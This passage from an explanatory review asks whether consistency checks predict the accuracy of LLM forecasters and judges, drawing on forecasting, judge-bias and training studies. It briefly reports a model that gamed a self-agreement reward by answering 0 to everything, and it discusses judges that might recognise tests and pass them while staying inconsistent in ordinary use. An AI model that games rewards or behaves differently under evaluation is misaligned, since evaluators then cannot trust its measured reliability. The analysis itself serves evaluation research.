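guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

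The metric is zero when the two forecasts add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 51% yield only 0.0001, so small random differences hardly matter. A gap of the same size matters more when the forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1%, which fall ten points short of 100%, yield about 0.057. The metric also puts different checks on the same scale, which Fluri and colleagues' earlier measures did not.

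The table gives the correlation between this profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) equals Pr(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pr(A and B) is within the limits set by Pr(A) and Pr(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
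| Reworded questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Pr(A or B) is within the limits set by Pr(A) and Pr(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The remaining three checks had correlations between −0.11 and 0.63. The checks on conditional probability tracked accuracy best, perhaps because estimating how one event affects another is a large part of forecasting. The negation check looked useful on the website questions, but on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models.

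There were too few forecasters for precise estimates. With 12 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.49, and from about −0.8 to 0.3 for one of −0.36. The real uncertainty may be greater, because several forecasters were versions of the same model. The negative result for negation therefore doesn't show that consistency harms forecasts, but it does make the 0.60 from the other set unreliable. The result for conditional probability is harder to attribute to chance, because the correlation was high on both sets.

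The researchers excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, such as a basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, to make the test harder. A model that was terrible at both forecasting and consistency would have strengthened the correlation. But the rule would also exclude a forecaster that was consistent and confidently wrong, which is the kind a tester most needs to know about. A tester who didn't know the outcomes could not apply the rule.

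General ability may also explain much of the relation, since a more capable model will probably forecast better and make fewer logical errors even if neither causes the other. The researchers compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined score from the ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49. A developer who already knows which model is generally stronger may therefore learn little from the combined score, although the conditional probability check seems to add some information.

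These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they do not show that any one forecaster was more accurate on the questions where it was consistent. The models tested also failed often. For example, the reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule by at least 0.01 in more than half of pairs. Consistency may be a weaker indicator of accuracy among models that nearly always pass.

### The same answer fifty times

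*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked at individual answers instead. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students put difficult questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times and collecting 265,000 answers in total. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

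For each question, Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, then checked whether the most common answer was correct. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but modest for every model and type of question, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

The table shows what this means for the science questions. The last column follows from the other published figures and is approximate.

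| Model | Average agreement | Rank correlation | Wrong when at least 80% agree | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 76% | 0.21 | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82% | 0.35 | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 0.38 | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 0.20 | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers matched, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. It was slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4.1 Mini (48% against 52%), so a developer who chose the more consistent of the two would have picked the less accurate one. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, but the two models were equally accurate.

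Many of the errors were stable. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave mostly the same wrong answer for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Asking such a question another 50 times would make the wrong answer look more certain. Some of these errors may be faults in the benchmark, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

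Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 35%. Both models also avoided option D, regardless of its content. A model can therefore answer a repeated question consistently because it favors certain positions, which reordering the options would reveal.

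A smaller test with Anthropic's Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three models, with an average agreement of 94%, but it was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of such questions. The rank correlation was 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus. These figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions with ten answers each, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to GPT-4.1.

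In all of these tests, the models were answering exam questions, not judging other models' answers. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model may be right far more often when its answers agree. But if a model's agreement is close to 100% on every question, agreement still can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Repeatability, position and agreement with people

The same difficulty affects judges. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges from nine companies across about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability but had the strongest position bias. Gemini's share of verdicts for the answer in one position was 12.5 percentage points away from half, and Qwen's was even further away. The researchers ran every test at a temperature of zero, so high repeatability was to be expected and is little evidence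 of a judge's quality.

Position bias seems to track accuracy better, at least on questions with correct answers. The paper reports how well each judge agreed with the labels of three benchmarks, after correcting for chance agreement. Ranking the 21 judges by this agreement and by how little position bias they show gives a rank correlation of about 0.61 on JudgeBench, which labels answers by whether they are objectively correct, and about 0.50 on RewardBench. The correlation is only about 0.15 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, even though the researchers measured position bias on MT-Bench itself. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-strongest position bias but the third-highest agreement with people's preferences, while GPT-5.4 Mini had one of the weakest biases and the lowest agreement.

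This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the check works for facts and fails for preferences. With 21 judges, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value of about 0.5. The judges' scores were also much closer together on MT-Bench (0.38 to 0.51) than on JudgeBench (0.27 to 0.88), and noise can hide a real relationship when scores are so close.

### Judges that call everything a tie

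Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, use "dark current" to describe a judge's preference between two identical answers. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even when no light reaches them. Because the answers are identical, any verdict except a tie is a mistake, whether or not the question has a right answer, so the check is sound even for poems and moral choices.

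The test used two open models as judges and 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. A further set of comparisons paired each of the same answers with a worse one of similar length, to check whether the judges were also useful. Each judge had two sets of instructions, one neutral and one strict, and saw the unequal pairs in both orders, making 204 comparisons.

| Judge and instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Picked the better answer | Called a tie | Picked the worse answer |
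|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 14 | 28 |

The test on identical answers could not have distinguished these four combinations of judge and instructions. A judge counted as useful if the lower limit of the confidence interval for how often it picked the better answer was at least 75%. Both judges met this threshold with the neutral instructions and missed it with the strict ones. With the strict instructions, the lower limit was 53.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and 74.5% for Qwen3.6-35B, whose shortfall hardly matters in practice.

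The strict instructions made Qwen2.5-32B call ties more often, in about a third of comparisons, but did not necessarily make it worse at telling answers apart. When it named a winner, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% under the neutral instructions. A developer who can discard ties might therefore prefer the strict instructions, but an editor who must choose one of two stories would find them less useful.

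A judge can also be fairly accurate without passing the identical-answer test. With neutral instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers twice in 102 attempts. Usami and colleagues therefore could not rule out a true rate above 5%, their limit for this test. Yet the model picked the better answer in 89.2% of comparisons. It would rank below the strict version of Qwen2.5-32B if judged by the identical-answer test alone.

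In a larger test with 485 new questions, a third Qwen model never preferred one of two identical answers. With strict instructions, it picked the better answer 79.7% of the time overall, but only 37.7% on questions about following precise instructions. Its perfect record on identical answers therefore did not mean it was accurate across the whole benchmark.

### More accurate and less transitive

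Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict changes both its consistency and its accuracy, so researchers can check whether the two move together. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B as judges on MT-Bench. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers combined the results either by taking the more likely verdict in each order or by averaging the probabilities the judge gave each verdict. Accuracy here means agreement with human verdicts on pairs where those verdicts were unanimous.

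| Judge and method | Intransitive triples, no reasoning | Intransitive triples, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, likelier verdict | 2.2% | 2.6% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, averaged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, likelier verdict | 21.8% | 23.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averaged | 2.3% | 4.0% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

Reasoning raised both accuracy and the share of intransitive triples in every row. The first method often produces ties, and the researchers count a tie as a violation when it doesn't fit the other two verdicts. Averaging a judge's probabilities rarely produces an exact tie, so most of the violations in the rows that use averaging are probably cycles.

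The changes in transitivity were small, and reasoning does not always improve accuracy. On RewardBench with averaging, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6%. Still, a developer who chose between the two versions of Llama by counting transitivity violations would have picked the less accurate one.

A likely explanation is that reasoning makes a judge commit to one answer. Without reasoning, GPT-4o often gave some probability to each answer, but this spread almost disappeared when it reasoned first. A judge that gives A a 55% probability in one order and B a 60% probability in the other slightly favors B on average. If reasoning pushes it close to certainty each time, a weak preference can turn into a firm verdict in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning produced more cases of severe position bias.

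However, GPT-4o had fewer violations than Llama with both of these methods and was also more accurate. Transitivity can therefore help tell a strong judge from a weak one and still be a poor guide to which prompt makes a given judge more accurate. Averaging improved both consistency and accuracy in every case, so making a judge more consistent sometimes helps. But the forecasters' accuracy stayed much the same when researchers adjusted their forecasts to remove contradictions.

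### Choosing a check

A check is more likely to predict accuracy when passing it takes some of the same skill as the task and when judges differ in how well they do on the check. Conditional probability checks meet both conditions for the 2024 forecasters. Repeating a request meets neither for judges at a temperature of zero, since nearly all of them pass without needing to understand the items.

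Swapping the order of the items has reasonable support as a way to compare judges. In Liu and colleagues' earlier results for four judges of summaries, agreement with people rose with the order score but not with transitivity. Cycle rates are most useful for spotting weak judges, and they are useful only if the tester varies the order of the items. The test on identical answers can rule out a judge that reports differences where none exist, but a tester also needs to check whether the judge detects real ones.

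There is less evidence that consistency helps in deciding which of a single judge's verdicts to believe. Agreement between repeated answers is somewhat useful when it varies a lot from question to question, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but much less useful when a judge's answers almost always agree.

### From facts to taste

Applying these results to a judge of fiction assumes that the relation between consistency and accuracy carries over. There is good reason to expect the relation in forecasting, because true probabilities obey the laws of probability. A perfect forecaster would never break those laws, and the closer a forecaster gets to the true probabilities, the smaller its contradictions can be. The same argument works for stories only if some stories really are better than others. If none are, there are no correct verdicts, and a judge of fiction can become more consistent without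 becoming more accurate.

The relation between consistency and accuracy may be weaker for fiction than for forecasting, even if questions about fiction have right answers. In forecasting, much of the relation could come from general ability, which helps a model read questions carefully and keep track of numbers. Those skills would also help a judge of fiction avoid contradictions, but they might do little to help it tell whether an ending is moving or sentimental. A judge's skills can differ widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench but 20th for picking objectively correct answers on JudgeBench.

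The evidence from neighbouring subjects is not encouraging either. The negation check's correlation with accuracy was 0.60 on one set of forecasting questions and −0.36 on another set about the same few months. The researchers hope that consistency will also help to evaluate forecasts for 2028, and they have published 3,000 checks for that purpose. That is already an extrapolation, but anybody can test it in 2028, whereas no future event will show which of two stories is better.

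If a check predicted accuracy in chess, medicine, law and forecasting, that would be indirect evidence that it also predicts accuracy elsewhere. A tester could also see whether consistent judges do better on pairs of stories where almost all readers agree which is better. But those pairs are easy, such as a good story and a garbled copy, and a judge that gets them right may still choose poorly between two good stories.

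## Can a bad judge pass the checks?

Any judge that gives each text a fixed score and sticks to it will pass most consistency checks, wherever the score comes from. A judge that ranked stories by the first letter of their titles would never change its verdict when asked again, react to the order of two stories or produce a cycle. Here are three more plausible bad judges:

- The constant judge gives every story 5 out of 10 and calls every comparison a tie.
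- The length judge scores texts by their word count, so it always prefers the longer one.
- The genre judge scores each story as a careful reader would, then takes off three points if it is a romance.

| Check | Constant judge | Length judge | Genre judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when asked again | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same verdict when the order is swapped | Passes | Passes | Passes |
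| No preference between identical texts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No cycles | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Scores agree with comparisons | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same ranking after a faithful paraphrase | Passes | Fails if the other text becomes longer | Passes |
| Prefers a story to a copy without its last page | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Prefers a story to a copy padded with repeated paragraphs | Fails | Fails | Passes |

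In the last two checks, unlike the others, the tester knows which version is better. The genre judge still passes them because it takes three points off both a romance and its damaged copy.

Something like each of these judges exists. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that was rewarded on science problems whenever its answer matched the answer it gave most often. It learned to answer 0 to every problem. On one problem it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

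The length judge may be less of a worry than it was. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between a difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That correlation was measured with a single set of instructions, and it is surprisingly low if better answers tend to be a little longer. Xia and colleagues report that reward models prefer machine-written stories, which resembles the genre judge's prejudice.

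*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* points out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks on negation, rewording and expected evidence. The expected evidence check requires a forecast to equal the weighted average of the forecasts one would make after learning the answer to another question. By the paper's formulas, this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the basic conditional probability check because it gives a 50% chance to two events both happening, when its other forecasts imply 50% × 50%, or 25%.

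The researchers expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world, but that picture can be very crude. For example, a forecaster could treat every basic question as a separate coin toss, giving 50% to A, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B" and 50% to B given A. It would pass all ten checks without using any knowledge of the subjects it was asked about.

### When consistency becomes the target

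The same researchers tried to make a forecaster more accurate by removing its contradictions. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes related ones and puts them all to an ordinary model, GPT-4o-mini. It then finds the set of consistent forecasts that would let a bettor make the largest guaranteed profit against the model, and returns the one for the original question. In the betting example from the previous section, it would change the 50% forecast to about 45%. It can repeat the procedure on its own corrected forecasts, and did so up to four times in these experiments.

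Correcting the forecasts does not guarantee that they will be consistent. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a rewording of it 60%, and a rewording of the rewording 70%. Correction moves the first forecast to about 55% and the second to about 65%, still ten points apart.

In practice, ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the rules it used for its corrections. It improved most on negation and least on expected evidence, and correcting for negation and rewording together improved consistency on both. But neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. The experiments covered only a few combinations of rules because the method is expensive, so other combinations might do better.

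Fluri and colleagues had earlier tried to get the same effect with a prompt that told the models to write out the opposite of each question and then answer both at once. GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is about five questions out of 104 and could be due to chance, although GPT-3.5-turbo's rate also rose, from 30.8% to 41.3%. The prompt seemed to help GPT-3.5-turbo and hurt GPT-4 on Bayes' rule.

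A second prompt told the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. This did not clearly improve results even on reworded questions, partly because the models did not always produce the same standard form.

Training has worked better than prompting. Liu and colleagues developed REPAIR, a method that removes contradictions from a judge's training data. They took human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless labelling. REPAIR ranked the summaries by their wins and losses, then generated new comparisons that all fitted the ranking. In a further version, they added comparisons for the opposite question. They trained Llama 3 8B on each set and tested it on 200 new examples.

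| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict after a swap | Opposite verdict on the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus opposite questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Ordinary training on the noisy comparisons produced all of the gain in agreement with people and most of the gain in transitivity. Repairing the data made the judge more consistent but did not make it agree with people more often. As with ArbitrageForecaster, the improvement did not generalize, since the judge got better at opposite questions only after training on them. The repaired set was also about twice as large as the noisy one, which may explain some of its advantage.

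Consistency can still be useful when a program relies on it. Liu and colleagues tested a sorting method that compares only some of the pairs and infers the rest. With its results averaged over both orders of presenting each pair, Phi-3-mini produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.38 with human rankings, compared with 0.36 for GPT-3.5, even though it agreed with people slightly less often on single pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute its better rankings to its greater transitivity. But Mistral 7B, which was more transitive than either, reached only 0.31.

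In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed contradictory comparisons instead of replacing them. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare chatbot answers in both orders, and looked for groups of answers connected in a loop by wins and ties. Within each group they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that did not fit the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained one copy of a smaller Qwen model on the full set and another on the filtered set.

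Filtering cut the share of answers in such loops from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so it evidently mattered which data was removed. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

The measure that Yu and colleagues use also has a loophole. It records a tie whenever swapping two answers changes the verdict, and it ignores groups in which every pair is a tie. The constant judge would score a perfect 0%, and so would a judge that always picked whichever answer came first. The two measures in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, one for order swaps and one for rankings with ties allowed, have a similar weakness. If a tie counts as zero, a judge that calls every pair a tie has no violations on either measure.

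Some methods improve both consistency and accuracy. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, Wang and colleagues reduced transitivity violations by 10.8 to 36.9 percentage points without any training, and the judges' accuracy rose by 1.19% to 6.85%.

### Noise and shared error

Whether accuracy improves depends on what kind of error the judge makes. Suppose a forecaster's answers all share a bias *b*, and each also contains random noise with a standard deviation of *s*. If the forecaster averages its answers to *k* versions of a question,

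average squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*k*

With a bias of 0.05 and noise of 0.2, averaging two versions nearly halves the error, from 0.0425 to 0.0225. With a bias of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, the error also starts at 0.0425 but falls only to about 0.041. Averaging halves the random variance in both cases, so both forecasters become more consistent by the same proportion, but only the first becomes much more accurate. As with the bathroom scale, repetition reveals the noise *s* but not the bias *b*.

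The bias here is the error that the versions share. A tendency to give high probabilities to everything would cancel out between a question and its opposite, but overestimating one party's chances would not.

Training a model to agree with itself has a similar effect. In majority-vote training, a model answers each question many times and is rewarded for every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, this pushes the probability of the most likely answer to 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

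For example, suppose a model gives one answer to each question 70% of the time and another answer 30% of the time, and one of the two is correct. Training it to always give the more common answer makes it perfectly consistent. If that answer is correct on six questions out of ten, training raises the model's accuracy from 54% to 60%. If it is correct on only four out of ten, accuracy falls from 46% to 40%.

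A reward for matching the majority answer can be much more accurate than the majority answer itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect training rewards, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the majority answer is wrong, another wrong answer usually differs from it, so it correctly gets no reward.

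This advantage disappears as the answers become more alike. In one run covered by the review, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version of this problem with Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. The model's answers converged faster than when it trained on the correct answers, but its accuracy did not improve accordingly.

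The model that always answered 0 did worse than the simple calculation predicts because one wrong answer spread to every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests checking whether reward errors share a pattern across a batch of questions, since errors that push the model in the same direction add up, while others may largely cancel out. Better designs can also delay or prevent a collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), using rephrased questions alongside the originals kept the accuracy of the majority answers stable, while it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting.

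These models were solving problems instead of judging, but the same could happen to a judge. If a judge prefers the longer of two stories in 70% of runs, training it to agree with itself could make it prefer the longer story every time. The developer would see noise disappear and might take this for progress.

Another approach, called consistency training, teaches a model to ignore particular cues. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion. One version trained the model to produce the same output, and the other to have the same internal activity. Both made the model less likely to adopt the user's beliefs.

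The model is trained on its own responses, which avoids teaching it outdated answers but also reinforces its existing errors. If a judge marks down romances when nobody has expressed an opinion, this training would teach it to mark them down when somebody has.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four such methods with hints like "I believe the answer is B". After training, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount hints without learning to recognise good ones. The hints in training came before the answer options, and the effect was usually much weaker when the hint came after them. A tester who used only wrong hints placed before the options would have missed both results.

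### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

One way to catch the constant judge is to give credit for telling items apart. Weiss and Shanteau proposed such a measure for human experts in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They argue that an expert must treat similar items alike and must also show discrimination, meaning that the expert's verdicts differ between items that really differ. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides one by the other:

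index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

To calculate it, the tester has the judge score each of *n* items *r* times. If *m*ᵢ is the average score for item *i* and *M* is the average of all the scores,

discrimination = *r* × Σ(*m*ᵢ − *M*)² ÷ (*n* − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(score − *m*ᵢ)² ÷ (*n*(*r* − 1))

where the second sum covers every individual score. With many items, a judge that scores at random gets an index of about 1. In the following example, a careful judge and the genre judge each score four stories twice.

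| | Careful judge | Genre judge |
|---|---|---|
| Story A, crime | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Story B, romance | 8, 7 | 5, 4 |
| Story C, crime | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Story D, romance | 5, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Discrimination | 6.67 | 16.67 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Index | 13.3 | 33.3 |

The genre judge wrongly puts B below C, yet its index is two and a half times as high, because its bias spreads the scores out and the formula counts that spread as discrimination. The result depends on which stories are in the sample. If A and B had been the romances, the same bias would have squeezed the scores together and cut the index to 1.3.

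The other two bad judges also get odd results. The constant judge has no discrimination and no inconsistency, so its index is zero divided by zero. If it occasionally gave a 4 or a 6 at random, it would score about 1, a suitably poor result. The length judge also has no inconsistency, so its index is infinite on texts of different lengths.

Weiss and Shanteau showed in two studies that the index distinguished experts from other people, but they call it only a "partial definition" of expertise. It works best when the tester has good reason to think that judges respond to the right features of the items and differ mainly in how well they do so. That assumption is reasonable for trained professionals doing a familiar task, but it is in doubt for an AI judge.

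### Making items worse on purpose

A tester can learn more by damaging some of the items. The tester still won't know what score a story deserves, but will know which of its two versions should score higher. Fluri and colleagues did this by worsening criminal records, and *Tampered ML* did it by planting flaws.

The check needs to use several kinds of damage. Removing the last page catches the constant judge but not the length judge, which lowers its score because the story is shorter. Padding the story catches both. Other options are shuffling the scenes or giving a character knowledge she could not have. Some stories would improve without their last page, so readers should confirm that each change makes the story worse.

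To catch the genre judge, the tester has to compare a damaged story from one genre with an intact story from another. Suppose the tester damages story C, the weaker crime story, until a careful judge would give it 5. Romance B deserves about 7.5, so readers should agree that B is better, but the genre judge gives B 4.5 and prefers the damaged crime story. If the damage had taken C below 4.5, the genre judge would have picked B and the tester would have missed its prejudice. So the damage must be large enough for people to agree on which story is better, but not so large that it outweighs the prejudice.

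This only works if the tester suspects that genre matters. The same goes for setting, dialect, the author's nationality and many other features, and nobody can test them all.

### Hidden checks and deliberate searches

Developers can train a judge on some checks and hold others back for testing. In the REPAIR experiment, opposite questions were a held-out check until Liu and colleagues trained on them, and the judge's answers to those questions showed that it had not become more consistent in general. A held-out check loses its value if the developer keeps changing the judge until it passes, because the check has then become part of the training. The check also has to differ from the ones used in training by more than a few words. Moving hints to a different place in the prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did, is a good example of such a difference.

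*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* suggests making training on consistency harder to exploit by picking checks at random for each question, or by having a second system write checks that the model is likely to fail. In chess, deliberate searches for failures found more of the serious violations than random sampling did. Such a search would quickly expose the length judge, because it would only have to find a wordier paraphrase of the weaker text.

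Even an unlimited search for violations would not catch the genre judge, because it never breaks the rules on repetition, order or cycles. Catching it requires outside evidence. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a majority answer counted only if a computer could verify a formal proof of it. For three models, this worked as well on average as rewarding the correct answers. Fiction has no such proofs, so the evidence has to come from pairs whose order people agree on, such as a story and a damaged copy of it.

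### A judge that recognises the test

A capable judge might also detect that two questions belong to the same check. If a tester asks in one conversation which of two stories is better and then which is worse, the judge can make its second answer fit its first. The tester can prevent this by asking the two questions in separate conversations, so that the judge cannot see its earlier answer.

Asking the questions in separate conversations does not help if the judge has learned to recognise consistency checks. Questions written for a test often have a recognisable form, such as a forecast about "less than or equal to half" of the Senate. A judge could learn to turn such questions into a standard version and answer that. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first. Doing this for every question would make the judge more consistent,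 but a judge that did it only when a question looked like a test would pass the checks and still contradict itself when an editor asked about the same stories in ordinary language.

A judge could behave this way without any intention to deceive. Training that rewards matching answers on a narrow set of test questions could produce this behavior, just as consistency training mostly worked for hints placed where they had appeared during training. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could one day help detect lies, because they assume that being consistent is easier when telling the truth. That assumption becomes weaker if a judge can detect which of its answers will be compared.

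A tester can make tests harder to recognise by taking real users' requests, changing one thing in each, and mixing the altered versions in with other requests days apart. A much higher violation rate on these disguised requests than on the standard checks would suggest that the judge is consistent only when it recognises a test, although the disguised requests may also just be harder. If the two rates are similar, the judge may be equally consistent in both settings, or it may have recognised the disguised requests too.

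## What can consistency show on questions of taste and value?

Passing a consistency check is evidence that a judge is good only if bad judges are less likely to pass it. Suppose a tester thinks a judge is equally likely to be good or bad, and knows that good judges pass a certain check 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the judge is good once it has passed:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good judges ÷ pass rate of bad judges)

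The table converts these odds into probabilities for three different checks.

| Bad judges that pass | Probability that the judge is good after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

If bad judges pass 90% of the time, a pass is almost worthless, although a failure still counts for something.

Another check helps only if it catches bad judges that the others miss. Suppose half of all bad judges decide by position alone and always fail an order swap, while the other half share the genre judge's prejudice against romances and always pass. A judge that passes the swap then has a 66% chance of being good. The remaining bad judges are all prejudiced, and they also pass the checks on repetition and cycles, so adding those checks would not raise the figure.

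On factual questions, a tester can estimate how often good and bad judges pass a consistency check by trying it on judges of known accuracy. On questions of taste, the tester first has to decide which judges are bad, and people may disagree about that.

### When agreement makes a claim more likely

Philosophers have asked more generally whether claims that fit together are more likely to be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, because there are so many false stories they could have told instead.

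The same reasoning works for critics, if we assume that one of 100 stories really is the best. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of naming it and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one critic names story 37, it has a 10% chance of being the best. That chance rises to 55% if two critics independently name it, and to 93% if three do.

But agreement can't create credibility where there was none. If the critics all picked at random, story 37 would have a 1% chance of being the best however many of them named it. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses can support a claim even if the witnesses have no initial credibility. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved this false under the usual definition of independence, although Huemer now prefers a different definition, to which the proof doesn't apply.

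Even if the sources are independent and somewhat reliable, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a proof in 2003, and Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a numerical example. Three independent sources each report a different claim. Let *a*ᵢ be the probability, before anyone reports anything, that exactly *i* of the claims are false. The reliability *r* of a source depends on how much more likely it is to report a claim when the claim is true:

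1 − *r* = probability of the report if the claim is false ÷ probability of the report if it is true

After all three reports, the probability that all three claims are true is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁(1 − *r*) + *a*₂(1 − *r*)² + *a*₃(1 − *r*)³)

The table applies this to two sets of claims.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All true, before the reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
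| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with *r* = 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with *r* = 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. With less reliable sources, two false claims become a serious danger, and they are much more likely in the second set. Bovens and Hartmann define coherence by how the claims relate to one another, regardless of who reports them. So whichever set is more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other set at one of these two levels of reliability.

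Olsson proved a related result in 2005 for two witnesses who give identical reports. He fixed the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable but let the initial probability of their claim vary. He showed that no measure of coherence can both vary between such cases and always rise with the probability that the claim is true.

These results show that more coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, but the two may still tend to go together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that they usually do, for almost all of the established measures of coherence. Olsson also thinks that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

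### Why one judge is not several witnesses

All of this assumes independent sources, but the verdicts of a single AI judge come from one source. Bovens and Hartmann point out that several sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

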